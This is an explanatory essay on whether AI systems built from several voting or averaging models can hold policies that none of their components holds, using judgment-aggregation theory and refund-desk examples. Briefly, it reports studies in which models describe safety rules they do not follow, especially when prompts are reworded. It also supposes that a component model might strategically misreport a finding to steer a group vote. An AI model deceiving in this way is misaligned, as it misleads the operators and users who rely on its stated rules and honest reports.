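# Whether an AI system made of several models can endorse a policy that none of them represents

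## What the question asks

Many AI products that look like a single assistant run several learned models. A learned model is a program, now usually a large language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model is a *component* of a larger system when the system combines its output with the output of other models; two copies of one model with different instructions count as two components. The system sends a single reply, and it is not obvious whose position that reply expresses. Philosophers have long debated the same question about courts and companies, which can issue statements that each of their members would have put differently.

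Suppose a shop handles refund requests with four models. Three of them read each request and vote, and the majority decides. The first votes to approve if the customer has a receipt, the second if the request arrives within thirty days, and the third if the packaging is intact. The fourth model, whose instructions describe the three voters and how their votes are counted, writes to the customer: "I approve refunds when a request meets at least two of our three conditions." This is an accurate description of the majority's decisions. But each condition can be met or unmet, which gives eight possible cases, and each voter alone would decide two of them differently from the majority. The fourth model wrote "I" although it did not vote, and none of the voters uses the rule it describes.

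Working systems with this structure exist. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a small program that sends a question to several commercial models and has them review and rank one another's answers. A "Chairman LLM" then produces the final response, according to his description, which is reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council*. The single voice is a design choice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) separates multi-agent systems, in which several programs divide up a task, from multi-persona systems, which show the user several characters that typically run on the same model. The refund desk is a multi-agent system with a single persona, so the customer can't tell from the pronoun how many models contributed to the answer.

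### How systems combine models

An *ensemble* runs several models on the same input and merges their outputs. A voting ensemble merges them by counting votes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, describes a vote with three judges that each label a solution correct or incorrect. A label with at least two votes wins, and if neither gets two, the verdict is "undefined". A system can also draw several answers from one model and vote among those, as *SWRouter* (2026) notes.

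An averaging ensemble can merge its models' outputs earlier, while the text is being written. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles that average these probabilities across models, pick the next token from the average and feed it back to every model. Suppose three models must begin a reply with "yes" or "no", and they give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is about 0.57, which favours "yes", whereas a vote among the same models would favour "no" by two to one.

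A *router* predicts which model will handle a request best or most cheaply and sends the request to that model alone. Chen and colleagues also classify routing as a kind of ensemble, but a router doesn't merge the models or their outputs. One model writes each answer, so a policy that none of the models follows has to come from how the router distributes requests among them.

In a filter with a fallback model, one model answers by default and a separate classifier checks the request or the draft reply. If the classifier flags it, a second model answers instead. *SWRouter* describes similar systems called cascades, but these try models in sequence according to estimated difficulty, confidence or cost.

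Some systems let the models read one another's judgements before reaching a verdict. In the debate procedure of *SLMJury*, three models first give separate verdicts. In each later round, every model sees its own last judgement and those of its peers, then revises. The debate stops when they all agree or after five rounds, in which case the majority label stands. Other systems have a further model write up the outcome of the discussion. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses such a moderator for panels of models that look for faulty steps in written reasoning, and compares its verdict with those of two mechanical rules. One rule flags every step that any juror flagged, and the other flags only steps that more than half of the jurors flagged independently. On the four panels of mixed models, the majority rule was the most precise of the three methods but caught only 38 to 63% of the faulty steps. The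 two mechanical rules produced different panel verdicts from the same independent opinions.

### What a system does, states and endorses

"Policy" can mean three things here. A system's *behavioural policy* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it follows. Every working system has one, whether or not anyone has described it. A *stated policy* is a rule or position that the system expresses in words or that appears in a document governing it. A stated policy is an *endorsed policy* if the system also acts on it, gives reasons for it and corrects its own departures from it.

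The refund desk could acquire a behavioural policy, a stated policy and an endorsed policy one at a time. In its first month, the fourth model writes only "approved" or "refused". The desk then has a behavioural policy of approving refunds when two out of three conditions are met, but no stated policy. In the second month, the shop adds a description of the voters and the count to the fourth model's instructions, and the replies begin to state the two-condition rule. Now suppose the second voter misreads a date, and the desk refuses a customer who has a receipt and applied in time but tore the packaging. The reply gives both the rule and the refusal, and nothing in the system reacts to the conflict. The desk has stated a policy but does not endorse it. It would begin to endorse the policy when it checks each decision against the rule, reverses those that conflict with it, and can explain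 to a customer why the rule is what it is. This is a functional definition, and a sceptic may think a checking routine is not enough to count as endorsement.

Even a single model can state one policy and follow another. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to describe their safety rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then tested them in fresh conversations. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B described an absolute refusal in 36 of the 45 categories, but its behaviour matched those absolute rules on about 21% of the test prompts, averaged over categories. Much of the gap comes from rewording, since the model refused 56% of the harmful prompts in their basic form and 19% of the reworded ones. Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules on the ground that it was not among the models tested, but it was one of the four, so the classification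 is less independent than it looks.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on a different task. Three models expressed strong or absolute commitment to their rules in every run, but broke those rules under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2% of runs. An operator who only asked the models about their commitment could not have told which runs broke the rules.

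Whether a combined system differs from all its parts, whether its positions are consistent with one another, and whether it endorses anything are three separate questions. Arithmetic is enough to show that the refund desk's rule differs from every voter's rule. But majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other even when each voter's own views are consistent, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the case of three experts whose majorities accept p, accept "if p then q" and reject q. And a system could differ from all its parts and be perfectly consistent without endorsing anything.

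### When no component represents the policy

"No component *represents* the policy" can mean that none would state it when asked alone, that none would follow it when run alone, or that none encodes it internally. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the second meaning when it defines emergent behaviours as those that a whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually.

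The readings give different answers once the policy is written down. Every voter could have the two-out-of-three rule in its prompt (the instructions that a model receives along with the request) but see only one field of the form: the receipt, the date or the state of the packaging. Any voter could then state the refund policy when asked, and each would encode the rule in the plain sense that its input contains the text. But none could follow the rule alone, because each has only one of the three facts. The claim that no component represents this policy is therefore true if representing a policy means being able to follow it alone, but false if it means being able to state it.

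A text in a model's input can also fail to govern its output even when no information is missing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) began from an incident in which an agent with the persona of Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul in the third person. The earlier conversation was intact, but the software had stopped re-inserting the persona description when a session resumed. In the experiments that followed, conversation history alone could maintain the persona for a while, but a single automated message could then return the model to its default assistant identity. The persona came back when the description was re-inserted.

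A component can also do the reverse and follow a policy that it would not state. OpenAI's o4-mini gave Mittal no testable description of its rules in 13 of the 45 categories, although it refused harmful prompts more reliably than the other three models. An ensemble of such models might have a refusal policy that every component follows but none would state.

What a model writes about itself is uncertain evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that such descriptions draw mostly on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. It reports that giving a model more information modestly improved how well its answers tracked its behaviour, while asking about the model itself did not. A component that states the policy correctly may therefore be describing assistants in general. But Mittal's four models gave the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories, so if they draw on a general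 picture of assistants, they do not seem to share the same one.

Encoding is the hardest of the three to test, and Mittal explicitly does not claim access to a model's internal policy. A formal model can settle by stipulation what each agent encodes. In *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, Kostka and Chudziak imagine three specialists that review a proposal, one for novelty, one for methodology and one for clarity. The proposal can be strong or weak on each criterion, which makes eight possibilities. Each specialist can distinguish strong from weak only on its own criterion, and must give equal probability to possibilities it cannot tell apart. Four of the eight are strong on that criterion, so a specialist can assign at most 0.25 to "strong on all three". A fourth agent, the critic, can tell all eight apart and initially assigns that outcome 0.4, which no specialist can do.

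But the critic encodes it, and in a real system the critic would be another language model. So "no component encodes it" is true only if the critic doesn't count as a component. The writer at the refund desk poses the same problem. Once its instructions describe the voters and the count, it might well state the two-out-of-three rule when queried on its own, and a claim about every component has to cover the writer too.

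### Whose position it could be

One view, which may be called the *summary view*, is that the reply reports only the balance of opinion among the components. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton for the general idea that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls such accounts "summative". One argument for the summary view is that anyone who knows the votes and the counting rule can already work out the decision, so a further "view of the system" would explain nothing. The summary view also easily accounts for majorities that contradict one another, since nobody expects an opinion poll to be coherent.

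The *agent view* holds that the position is the system's own if the whole behaves as an agent, meaning that it has states that work as beliefs and goals and guide what it does. The argument for this view is that ascribing a goal to the whole sometimes predicts its behaviour correctly even when no part pursues that goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of actor-critic learning, in which one part picks actions that the other rates highly, and the other tries to rate actions accurately. The pair maximises the reward, although neither part does.

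List accepts both kinds of group attitude but assigns them to different groups. On his view, teenagers as a generation have attitudes only in the summary sense, while a court or a company can have attitudes of its own, even on matters that most of its members have never considered. Not everyone accepts the second kind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts the view that a corporation is itself an agent with the view that collectives only add up the agency of their members. Group agency in AI is so far mostly conjecture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that future AI agents could form group agents with states distinct from those of their constituents, and gives automated corporations as the example.

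According to the *developer view*, the position belongs to the people who wrote the system. They chose the components, the counting rule and the instructions for the reply, so any intention behind the sentence is theirs. They can also change the rule or compensate a customer it misled, which no component can do.

Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal faced a version of this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. A chatbot on the airline's website had told a bereaved passenger that a reduced fare was available on application within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's words. The tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the company to pay $812.02. The ruling concerns the deploying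 company's liability for what the chatbot said, regardless of who built it. Air Canada was liable for a statement that contradicted its own written policy, so liability does not settle whose position a reply states. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List asks whether humans are always responsible for what companies and AI systems do, or whether such entities could bear responsibility themselves.

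Each view has a problem in the refund desk case. No voter has an opinion about "two conditions out of three", so it is unclear what the reply would be summarising. A count and a writer don't amount to much of an agent. The developer view attributes the policy to the shop's staff, but they may have installed three voters and a tally without ever having the resulting rule in mind.

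## How majority votes on connected questions become inconsistent

The agent view fits a group poorly if the group's positions contradict one another, since nobody could predict what it will do from what it accepts. In the standard example of how majority voting produces such contradictions, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it.

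| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge draws the right conclusion from his or her own findings. But majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. No judge holds this combination of views, so the court as a whole differs from each of its members, but only by being inconsistent.

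*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes the case from a 1993 article by the law and economics scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who saw a difficulty in how the court should count its votes. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and the court derives its verdict from those two results. Kornhauser named this conflict the *doctrinal paradox* in 1992, but similar examples appeared earlier. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) mentions one that Vacca published in 1921, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) traces a similar paradox back to the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837.

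In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem extends to any group that bases its views on reasons, and called it the *discursive dilemma*. The judges in the doctrinal paradox take the law as given, but in the discursive dilemma the group can also vote on the rule that connects the questions, as List explains in his online bibliography *Judgment aggregation* (2008). The emphasis also moved from the choice between two ways of counting to the contradiction itself, which remains no matter which questions the group treats as reasons and which as the conclusion.

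Majority votes can become inconsistent even when they are held months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and who must decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes bear on the September decision, but majority voting does not ensure that the result is consistent with them. An ensemble that answers related questions in separate conversations, with a new vote each time, can become inconsistent in the same way.

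### Voting on the rule

Suppose the three voters at the refund desk now see the whole form. They vote on whether the customer opened the packaging, whether opened packaging should mean a refusal, and whether to refuse this refund. Let p stand for "the customer opened the packaging" and q for "the desk should refuse the refund".

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
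| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The fourth model, which writes the reply from the majority results, would have to tell the customer that they opened the packaging, that the desk refuses refunds on opened packages, and that the desk approves their refund. In the earlier example, the desk broke its stated rule after a voter misread a date. Here every model that accepts the rule applies it correctly to the facts as it judges them, and the desk still breaks the rule.

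List's example of this agenda is a government that votes on whether it can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford one, and whether it should spend more on health care. This example is more useful than the contract case for a question about policies, because a policy is usually a rule of the form "if p then q". When components vote on both the rule and its application, a system can adopt a policy by majority vote and depart from it by majority vote in the same case.

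### Agendas, judgement sets and aggregation rules

The theory of judgement aggregation, which grew out of these examples, uses three formal notions. The *agenda*, X, is the set of propositions at issue. Whenever it contains a proposition, it also contains the negation. If ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then", the agenda at the refund desk is

X = {p, ¬p, p → q, ¬(p → q), q, ¬q}.

A member's *judgement set*, J, is the set of propositions in X that the member accepts. J is *complete* if it contains at least one of each proposition-negation pair in X, *consistent* if all its propositions can be true together, and *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition in X that follows from those in J. Acceptance is all or nothing here, so a member who is 60% sure of p either accepts p or does not. List and Pettit leave combining degrees of confidence to a different theory.

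An *aggregation rule*, F, is a function that takes the judgement sets of the n members and returns one collective judgement set, F(J₁, …, Jₙ). Majority voting is the function

F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {r ∈ X : more than n/2 of the sets J₁, …, Jₙ contain r}.

These definitions follow List. In the 2002 paper, List and Pettit used a weaker notion of consistency, which forbids only accepting both a proposition and its negation. The set {p, p → q, ¬q} is consistent by that standard. It becomes inconsistent only when deductive closure adds q, which is why their theorem requires closure as well as consistency.

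The dilemma does not depend on how standard propositional logic reads p → q, because the three majorities conflict on any reading that lets one infer q from p and the rule. The standard reading counts p → q as false only when p is true and q is false. This is strange for a policy, because anyone who thinks the customer left the packaging sealed would automatically count as accepting the rule about opened packages. Model C can instead accept the rule on its merits.

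### Why it takes three propositions

On some agendas, majority votes are always consistent if each member is. Suppose the only conflict is between "approve" and "refuse", which cannot both be right. Any two majorities share at least one member, so "approve" and "refuse" could both win a majority only if some member accepted both, which a consistent member would not do.

The argument fails for three propositions that conflict only when all three are combined. Any two majorities overlap, but three majorities need not share a member. At the refund desk, A and B accept p, A and C accept the rule, and B and C reject the refusal. Each pair of majorities shares one model, but no model belongs to all three.

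Such a group of propositions is called a *minimally inconsistent* set, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any member is removed. The set {p, p → q, ¬q} is an example. List reports that majority voting can produce an inconsistent result whenever an agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. For any such set, this happens when three voters each reject a different proposition and accept all the others. Each voter is consistent, because the set is consistent without the proposition they reject. Yet every proposition gets at least two of the three votes, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set.

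Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, gives a test for cases where the rule is fixed and the members vote on everything else. The test rewrites the rule as a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its alternatives to hold. Majority voting is certain to respect the rule exactly when the rule can be written using only clauses with at most two alternatives. "If the system suspects fraud, refuse" passes, because it amounts to "no suspicion of fraud, or refuse". The refund desk's rule of approving when two out of three conditions are met fails, because it implies the clause "no receipt, or late, or approve", and every way of writing the rule needs a clause with more than two alternatives. If each voter judged all three conditions and then voted on the refund, the desk could find that a customer had a receipt and applied in time, and still refuse.

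Grandi finds the same structure in the paradox that Condorcet published in 1785, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The requirement that a ranking not be circular also needs clauses with three alternatives.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives to majority voting fails too. Their theorem applies to any agenda that contains two unconnected propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and the negations of all three, and it covers aggregation rules that meet three conditions.

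- *Universal domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgement sets.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members exchange their judgement sets.
- *Systematicity*: whether the collective set contains a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

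The theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all three conditions and always returns a collective set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The contract case proves the result for three members. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant breached it", so that "p and q" amounts to liability. Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for the judges' votes. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and judges 2 and 3 accept the negation of "p and q", so each of these three propositions has exactly two supporters. Systematicity means that whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on which judges support it, and anonymity reduces this to how many do. The collective set therefore contains either all three propositions or none of them.

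If the group's set of judgments contains p, q and "not both", deductive closure adds "p and q", which contradicts "not both". If the set contains none of the three, completeness requires it to contain "p and q", because it lacks "not both". Deductive closure then adds p, which contradicts the assumption that the set lacks p. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

List and Pettit extend the argument to any larger odd number of members by adding pairs whose votes cancel out, with one member accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. For an even number, they construct a tie in which equal numbers accept "p and q" and "not both p and q", so the collective set must contain both of these propositions or neither. List adds that the theorem holds for agendas with "if p then q" (p → q) in place of "p and q". At the refund desk, p, p → q and ¬q have two supporters each.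 Accepting all three is inconsistent, and so is rejecting all three, because that means accepting ¬p and ¬(p → q), and in standard logic p → q can be false only if p is true.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also covers rules that require two thirds of the votes, unanimity, or only a minority. If the court in the contract case required unanimity, it would make no findings, because the judges disagree on every question. Its judgement set would be consistent but empty, and so incomplete.

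The theorem assumes that the members are perfectly rational, which List and Pettit concede is rarely true. This assumption makes the result stronger, because a rule that also has to handle inconsistent members must still handle consistent ones, which is already impossible. Replacing the judges with less consistent language models therefore does not avoid the problem.

Anyone who wants a consistent group must give up one of the conditions, and systematicity is the easiest to doubt. List and Pettit call it more controversial than the other two. It is not clear why a refund desk should use the same method to decide whether the packaging is open and what to do about open packaging. The shop could write the rule itself and let the models vote on the facts, which is one of several solutions that groups use in practice.

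Anonymity is also less compelling for software than for people. Citizens and judges can claim an equal say as a matter of fairness, but an engineer who knows that one model is more accurate has good reason to give its vote more weight.

### What happens when the conditions are weaker

Giving up anonymity achieves little on its own. Pauly and van Hees, whose theorem List summarises, showed that if the other conditions are kept, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the collective set is always that of one particular member. Giving the more accurate model extra weight therefore prevents contradictions only if that model decides every vote. The ensemble would then be consistent, but it would follow the same policy as that model run alone, so it could not have a policy that no component follows.

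Other theorems replace systematicity with a weaker condition, *independence*, which still requires the group to settle each proposition by looking only at the votes on that proposition, but allows a different standard for each. Suppose that a rule satisfies universal domain and independence, returns complete and consistent sets, and adopts the members' judgement set whenever they all hold the same one. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes the agendas on which such a rule must still be a dictatorship. They are the agendas that meet a technical condition and in which a chain of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, where each inference may use other propositions on the agenda as assumptions. The result is the counterpart of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rankings of candidates.

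The refund desk's agenda and the contract agenda both lack such chains between some of their propositions. For example, denying that there was a contract never helps to establish a breach. A court could therefore accept each proposition (contract, breach and liability) only if all three judges accept it. All three judges hold the defendant liable exactly when all three find both a contract and a breach, so the verdict always matches the findings. The rule treats the judges equally, so none of them is a dictator. In the contract case, the court would find no contract, no breach and no liability.

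The court's rule is not impartial between yes and no, because it answers every disputed question in the defendant's favour. Dietrich and List (2005) call a rule *unbiased* if it applies the same standard to each proposition as to its negation. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, they prove that on most of the agendas theorists have studied, including both of those discussed here, every unbiased rule that respects unanimity and always returns a complete and consistent set of judgments is a dictatorship. An ensemble that votes on each proposition separately can therefore stay consistent in all cases only if it follows one component or favours some answers over their negations. Someone has to choose which answers to favour. At the refund desk that would presumably be the shop, which gives the developer view some support.

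### How often it happens

The theorems show that some combinations of judgements produce inconsistent majorities, but not how common those combinations are. The contract agenda allows four consistent sets of judgements: both a contract and a breach, a contract only, a breach only, or neither. If three judges each hold one of these sets, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations.

The majorities conflict when at least two judges accept the contract, at least two accept the breach, and at most one accepts both. At least one judge must accept both, because otherwise the two majorities would require four judges. So exactly one accepts both, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. The three judges can fill these roles in six ways. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four judgement sets, and the judges decide independently, the chance of an inconsistent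 result is 6/64, or about 9%.

The chance of an inconsistent majority depends on what counts as consistent. When "if p then q" has its standard logical meaning, the refund agenda also allows four judgement sets, and the chance is again 6 in 64. If a model may instead reject the rule about packaging for any reason, whatever it thinks about this customer, consistency excludes only accepting p and the rule while rejecting q. Seven judgement sets remain, and the same six combinations of the models' judgement sets are now 6 out of 343, which is less than 2%.

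The chance of inconsistent majority judgements also depends on how likely each judgement set is. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates this chance for groups of different sizes, assuming that members judge independently and with the same probabilities. The table gives some of the results, rounded to whole percentages. The first column lists the probabilities that a member accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither.

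| Both / first only / second only / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.49 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.11 | 12% | 36% | 58% | 78% |
| 0.51 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.09 | 12% | 34% | 42% | 22% |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

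When all four sets are equally likely, each premise wins a majority half the time, so both do a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of a large group accepts both premises, so the conclusion almost never wins, even when both premises do, which explains the 25% in the first row. As the group grows, small departures from equal probabilities can push the chance of inconsistency toward 100% or zero. It approaches 100% if a member is more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both, and zero if any one of these inequalities is reversed. This is because vote shares in a very large group settle close to the underlying probabilities, which therefore determine whether the majorities conflict.

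Groups of moderately reliable members are prone to inconsistency. Suppose that both premises are true and that each member has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the other. Each member then has only a 36% chance of accepting both. Three such members contradict themselves as a group about 12% of the time, and in a large group the majority is almost certain to be right about both premises but wrong about the conclusion. List shows that inconsistency becomes unlikely in large groups only when each member is more likely than not to be right about both premises. If members are equally reliable on each premise, this requires an accuracy above about 71% on each.

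List acknowledges that results about large groups can seem irrelevant to courts, which rarely have more than a handful of judges. They are more relevant to an ensemble that puts the same prompt to one model many times and votes among the answers. The draws are independent and have the same probabilities, as List's calculation assumes, whereas this is doubtful for human judges. If the model accepts each premise in 60% of its answers and both in 36%, a couple of hundred draws will almost always give an inconsistent set of majorities. Drawing more answers, which is supposed to make the system more reliable, makes inconsistency more likely. Three components that always agree can never produce the dilemma, because with three members it requires three different judgement sets.

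Liu and Xia drop the assumption that all members have the same probabilities. In their model, an adversary assigns each member a distribution from a fixed collection to make inconsistency as likely or as unlikely as possible. The distributions can be related in any way, but the random noise around them must be independent. They proved that as the group grows, the chance of inconsistency is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. The 1/√n case arises only when the conclusion repeats or negates a single premise. When the conclusion depends on two premises, as in the contract case, the chance in large groups therefore either vanishes quickly or stays above a fixed level.

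The collection determines which of these happens. If every available distribution gives a member a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both premises, the chance of a contradiction shrinks exponentially even when the adversary tries to cause one. If the collection consists of the equal probabilities in the first row of the table and a distribution close to the last row, the chance of a contradiction stays above a fixed level even when the adversary tries to prevent one. The theorem also settles cases of identical probabilities that List had left open, and confirms that with equal probabilities the chance of a contradiction in the contract case does not approach zero.

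These are calculations and simulations, not observations of real groups. Liu and Xia say there is little data to test them on, because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and keep their deliberations private. Common ways of voting also hide the inconsistency. A court that votes only on liability can't tell whether its majorities on the connected questions conflict, nor can the operator of an ensemble that merges only final answers. To measure how often this happens in such a system, the operator would have to record each model's answer to every connected question.

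## Procedures that keep a group consistent, and positions no member holds

A group can consistently hold a position that none of its members holds. Suppose three models vote on three unrelated clauses for a shop's terms of sale: free delivery on large orders, gift wrapping on request, and support by telephone. Model A accepts the first two, B the first and third, and C the last two. Each clause gets two votes, so the shop adopts all three. The resulting terms are consistent, although no model accepted all three clauses.

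Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied the same effect in referendums. Three yes-or-no propositions allow eight ways of voting, and the winning combination can be the one the fewest voters chose. They also give a real example from California, in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

Majority voting can easily produce a set of answers that no member holds. If three members answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is about an 83% chance that none of them agrees with the majority on all ten. Nobody would say the coins or the tally had a view of their own, so the fact that no member holds a position is, by itself, little evidence that the group does.

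### A refund that every model would refuse

The conflict can be sharper when the questions are connected. Suppose the shop now pays a refund if and only if the customer meets all three conditions, and each of three models reads the whole form.

| | Receipt? | In time? | Packaging intact? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Model B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model C | no | yes | yes | no |
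| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each model finds that a different condition fails, so all three would refuse to pay. But each condition still has two votes in its favor, so if the desk decides each condition by majority vote and then applies the rule, it pays. The desk then accepts that it should pay, though no model does, whereas every clause in the terms of sale had majority support.

The case follows an example in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), in which the employees who own a company must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose forgoing the rise, even though two of the three accept each point.

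In the contract case, a court that derives its verdict from the majority findings still takes a position that a member holds, since it matches Judge 1's exactly. When two conditions pass, at least one member always holds the group's position, because the two majorities overlap, but when three pass, there may be no such member.

### Voting on the reasons

The refund desk pays the refund if it uses the *premise-based procedure*. Porello (2017) defines this procedure in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* by dividing the agenda into premises and conclusions. The group takes a majority vote on each premise, then accepts every conclusion that follows from the premises it accepted. The refund desk's premises are the three conditions, and the shop has fixed the rule that connects them to payment.

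This procedure works for any combination of consistent votes and treats the models equally, so it keeps universal domain and anonymity. It gives up systematicity, because the desk uses the votes on each condition to decide whether to accept that condition but ignores the votes on payment. Porello points out that in the court case only a minority of the judges takes the step from the premises to the conclusion, which makes it a step in the group's reasoning. At the refund desk, no model takes that step, and the inference happens only in the code that combines the votes.

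Overriding a unanimous verdict seems a serious drawback. A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* objects that "the majority" is a different majority each time, and that it is wrong to round divided votes off to true or false and then draw inferences from them. The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the models are. Suppose each condition is as likely to hold as not, and each model judges each condition correctly with probability *a*, independently of everything else. After a two-to-one vote in favour, the probability that the condition holds is *a*, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two. The probability that all three conditions hold is *a*³, which is above one half only if *a* is above about 0.79. If the models are right 75% of the time, the customer probably fails at least one condition and the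 unanimous refusal is probably correct, whereas if they are right 90% of the time, the payment is probably correct.

The procedure also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose Model A judges that the packaging is damaged and favors refusal. If it votes honestly, the desk pays. If it also denies that the customer has a receipt, that condition fails by two votes to one and the desk refuses. B and C could each do something similar. A model that only reports what it reads on the form would have no reason to do this, but one rewarded in training for the final decision might learn to.

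The result can also change with the choice of premises. Suppose the form merges the first two conditions into one question, asking whether the customer has a receipt and applied in time. Only A would answer yes, so the merged condition fails and the desk refuses, although no model's judgments have changed. List and Pettit regard giving priority to some propositions as a promising solution where the group can agree on which ones. Often an outside authority has already made that choice, as whoever writes the form does at the refund desk. Pettit mentions trusts that follow a trustee's instructions and companies that must comply with policies their shareholders endorse.

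When a single reason is enough for a positive decision, the premise-based procedure can instead produce a negative decision that most members oppose. In another of Pettit's examples, a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but each ground loses by two votes to one, so the court denies the retrial under this procedure.

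### Voting on the result

Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the models vote only on whether to pay, and the desk refuses. This matches their unanimous verdict, but the group makes no findings on the conditions, so its judgement set is incomplete. As List (2002) notes in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, the procedure also violates systematicity, because it uses the majority on the conclusion and ignores the majorities on the premises.

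If the customer asks why, A would cite the packaging, B the date and C the receipt, but two of the three models reject each explanation. The desk can state its rule and its decision but can't explain how the rule led to the decision, so it doesn't yet endorse its policy.

Pettit adds that the group can keep the conclusion and give up a premise, an option legal writers had passed over because courts treat their premises as fixed. The desk could stand by its refusal, accept that the customer has a receipt and applied in time, and infer that the packaging is damaged. This gives the customer a coherent explanation, but it is A's position. Giving up the date instead produces B's position, and giving up the receipt produces C's. In each case, the desk gets a reason only by overruling two models on one condition, which again violates systematicity.

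### Fixing the order of the votes

A group that doesn't want to choose which verdict to give up can let the order of its votes decide. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) analyses a procedure in which a group considers propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions already imply an answer, the group adopts that answer. Otherwise it follows the majority.

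List's example is a government with three members who vote on spending more on education, health care and defence. All of them think that all three increases together would require a tax rise. Each supports a different two of the increases, and none wants higher taxes. If the government rules out a tax rise first, it can approve the increases for education and health care but must reject the one for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it will already have approved all three increases and must accept a tax rise that every member opposes.

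The refund case has the same structure. With the rule fixed, any three of the four majority verdicts are consistent, but together they contradict the fourth, so the desk has to decide the last question against the majority. Payment comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, and in those the desk pays. In the other 18 it refuses, and the reason it can give is that the condition decided last was not met. If the models also vote on the rule, and vote on it last, the desk has to reject the rule even though all of them accept it.

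This procedure keeps universal domain and anonymity but gives up systematicity, since whether the group accepts a proposition depends on its place in the sequence and on the votes about other propositions. List proves that different orders can lead to contradictory results exactly when the initial verdicts are inconsistent. Individuals can have this problem too. Gold and List (2004) use the model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects, in which a person's choice changes with how a problem is presented. An individual can avoid the problem by holding consistent views, but a group can have it even when every member's views are consistent.

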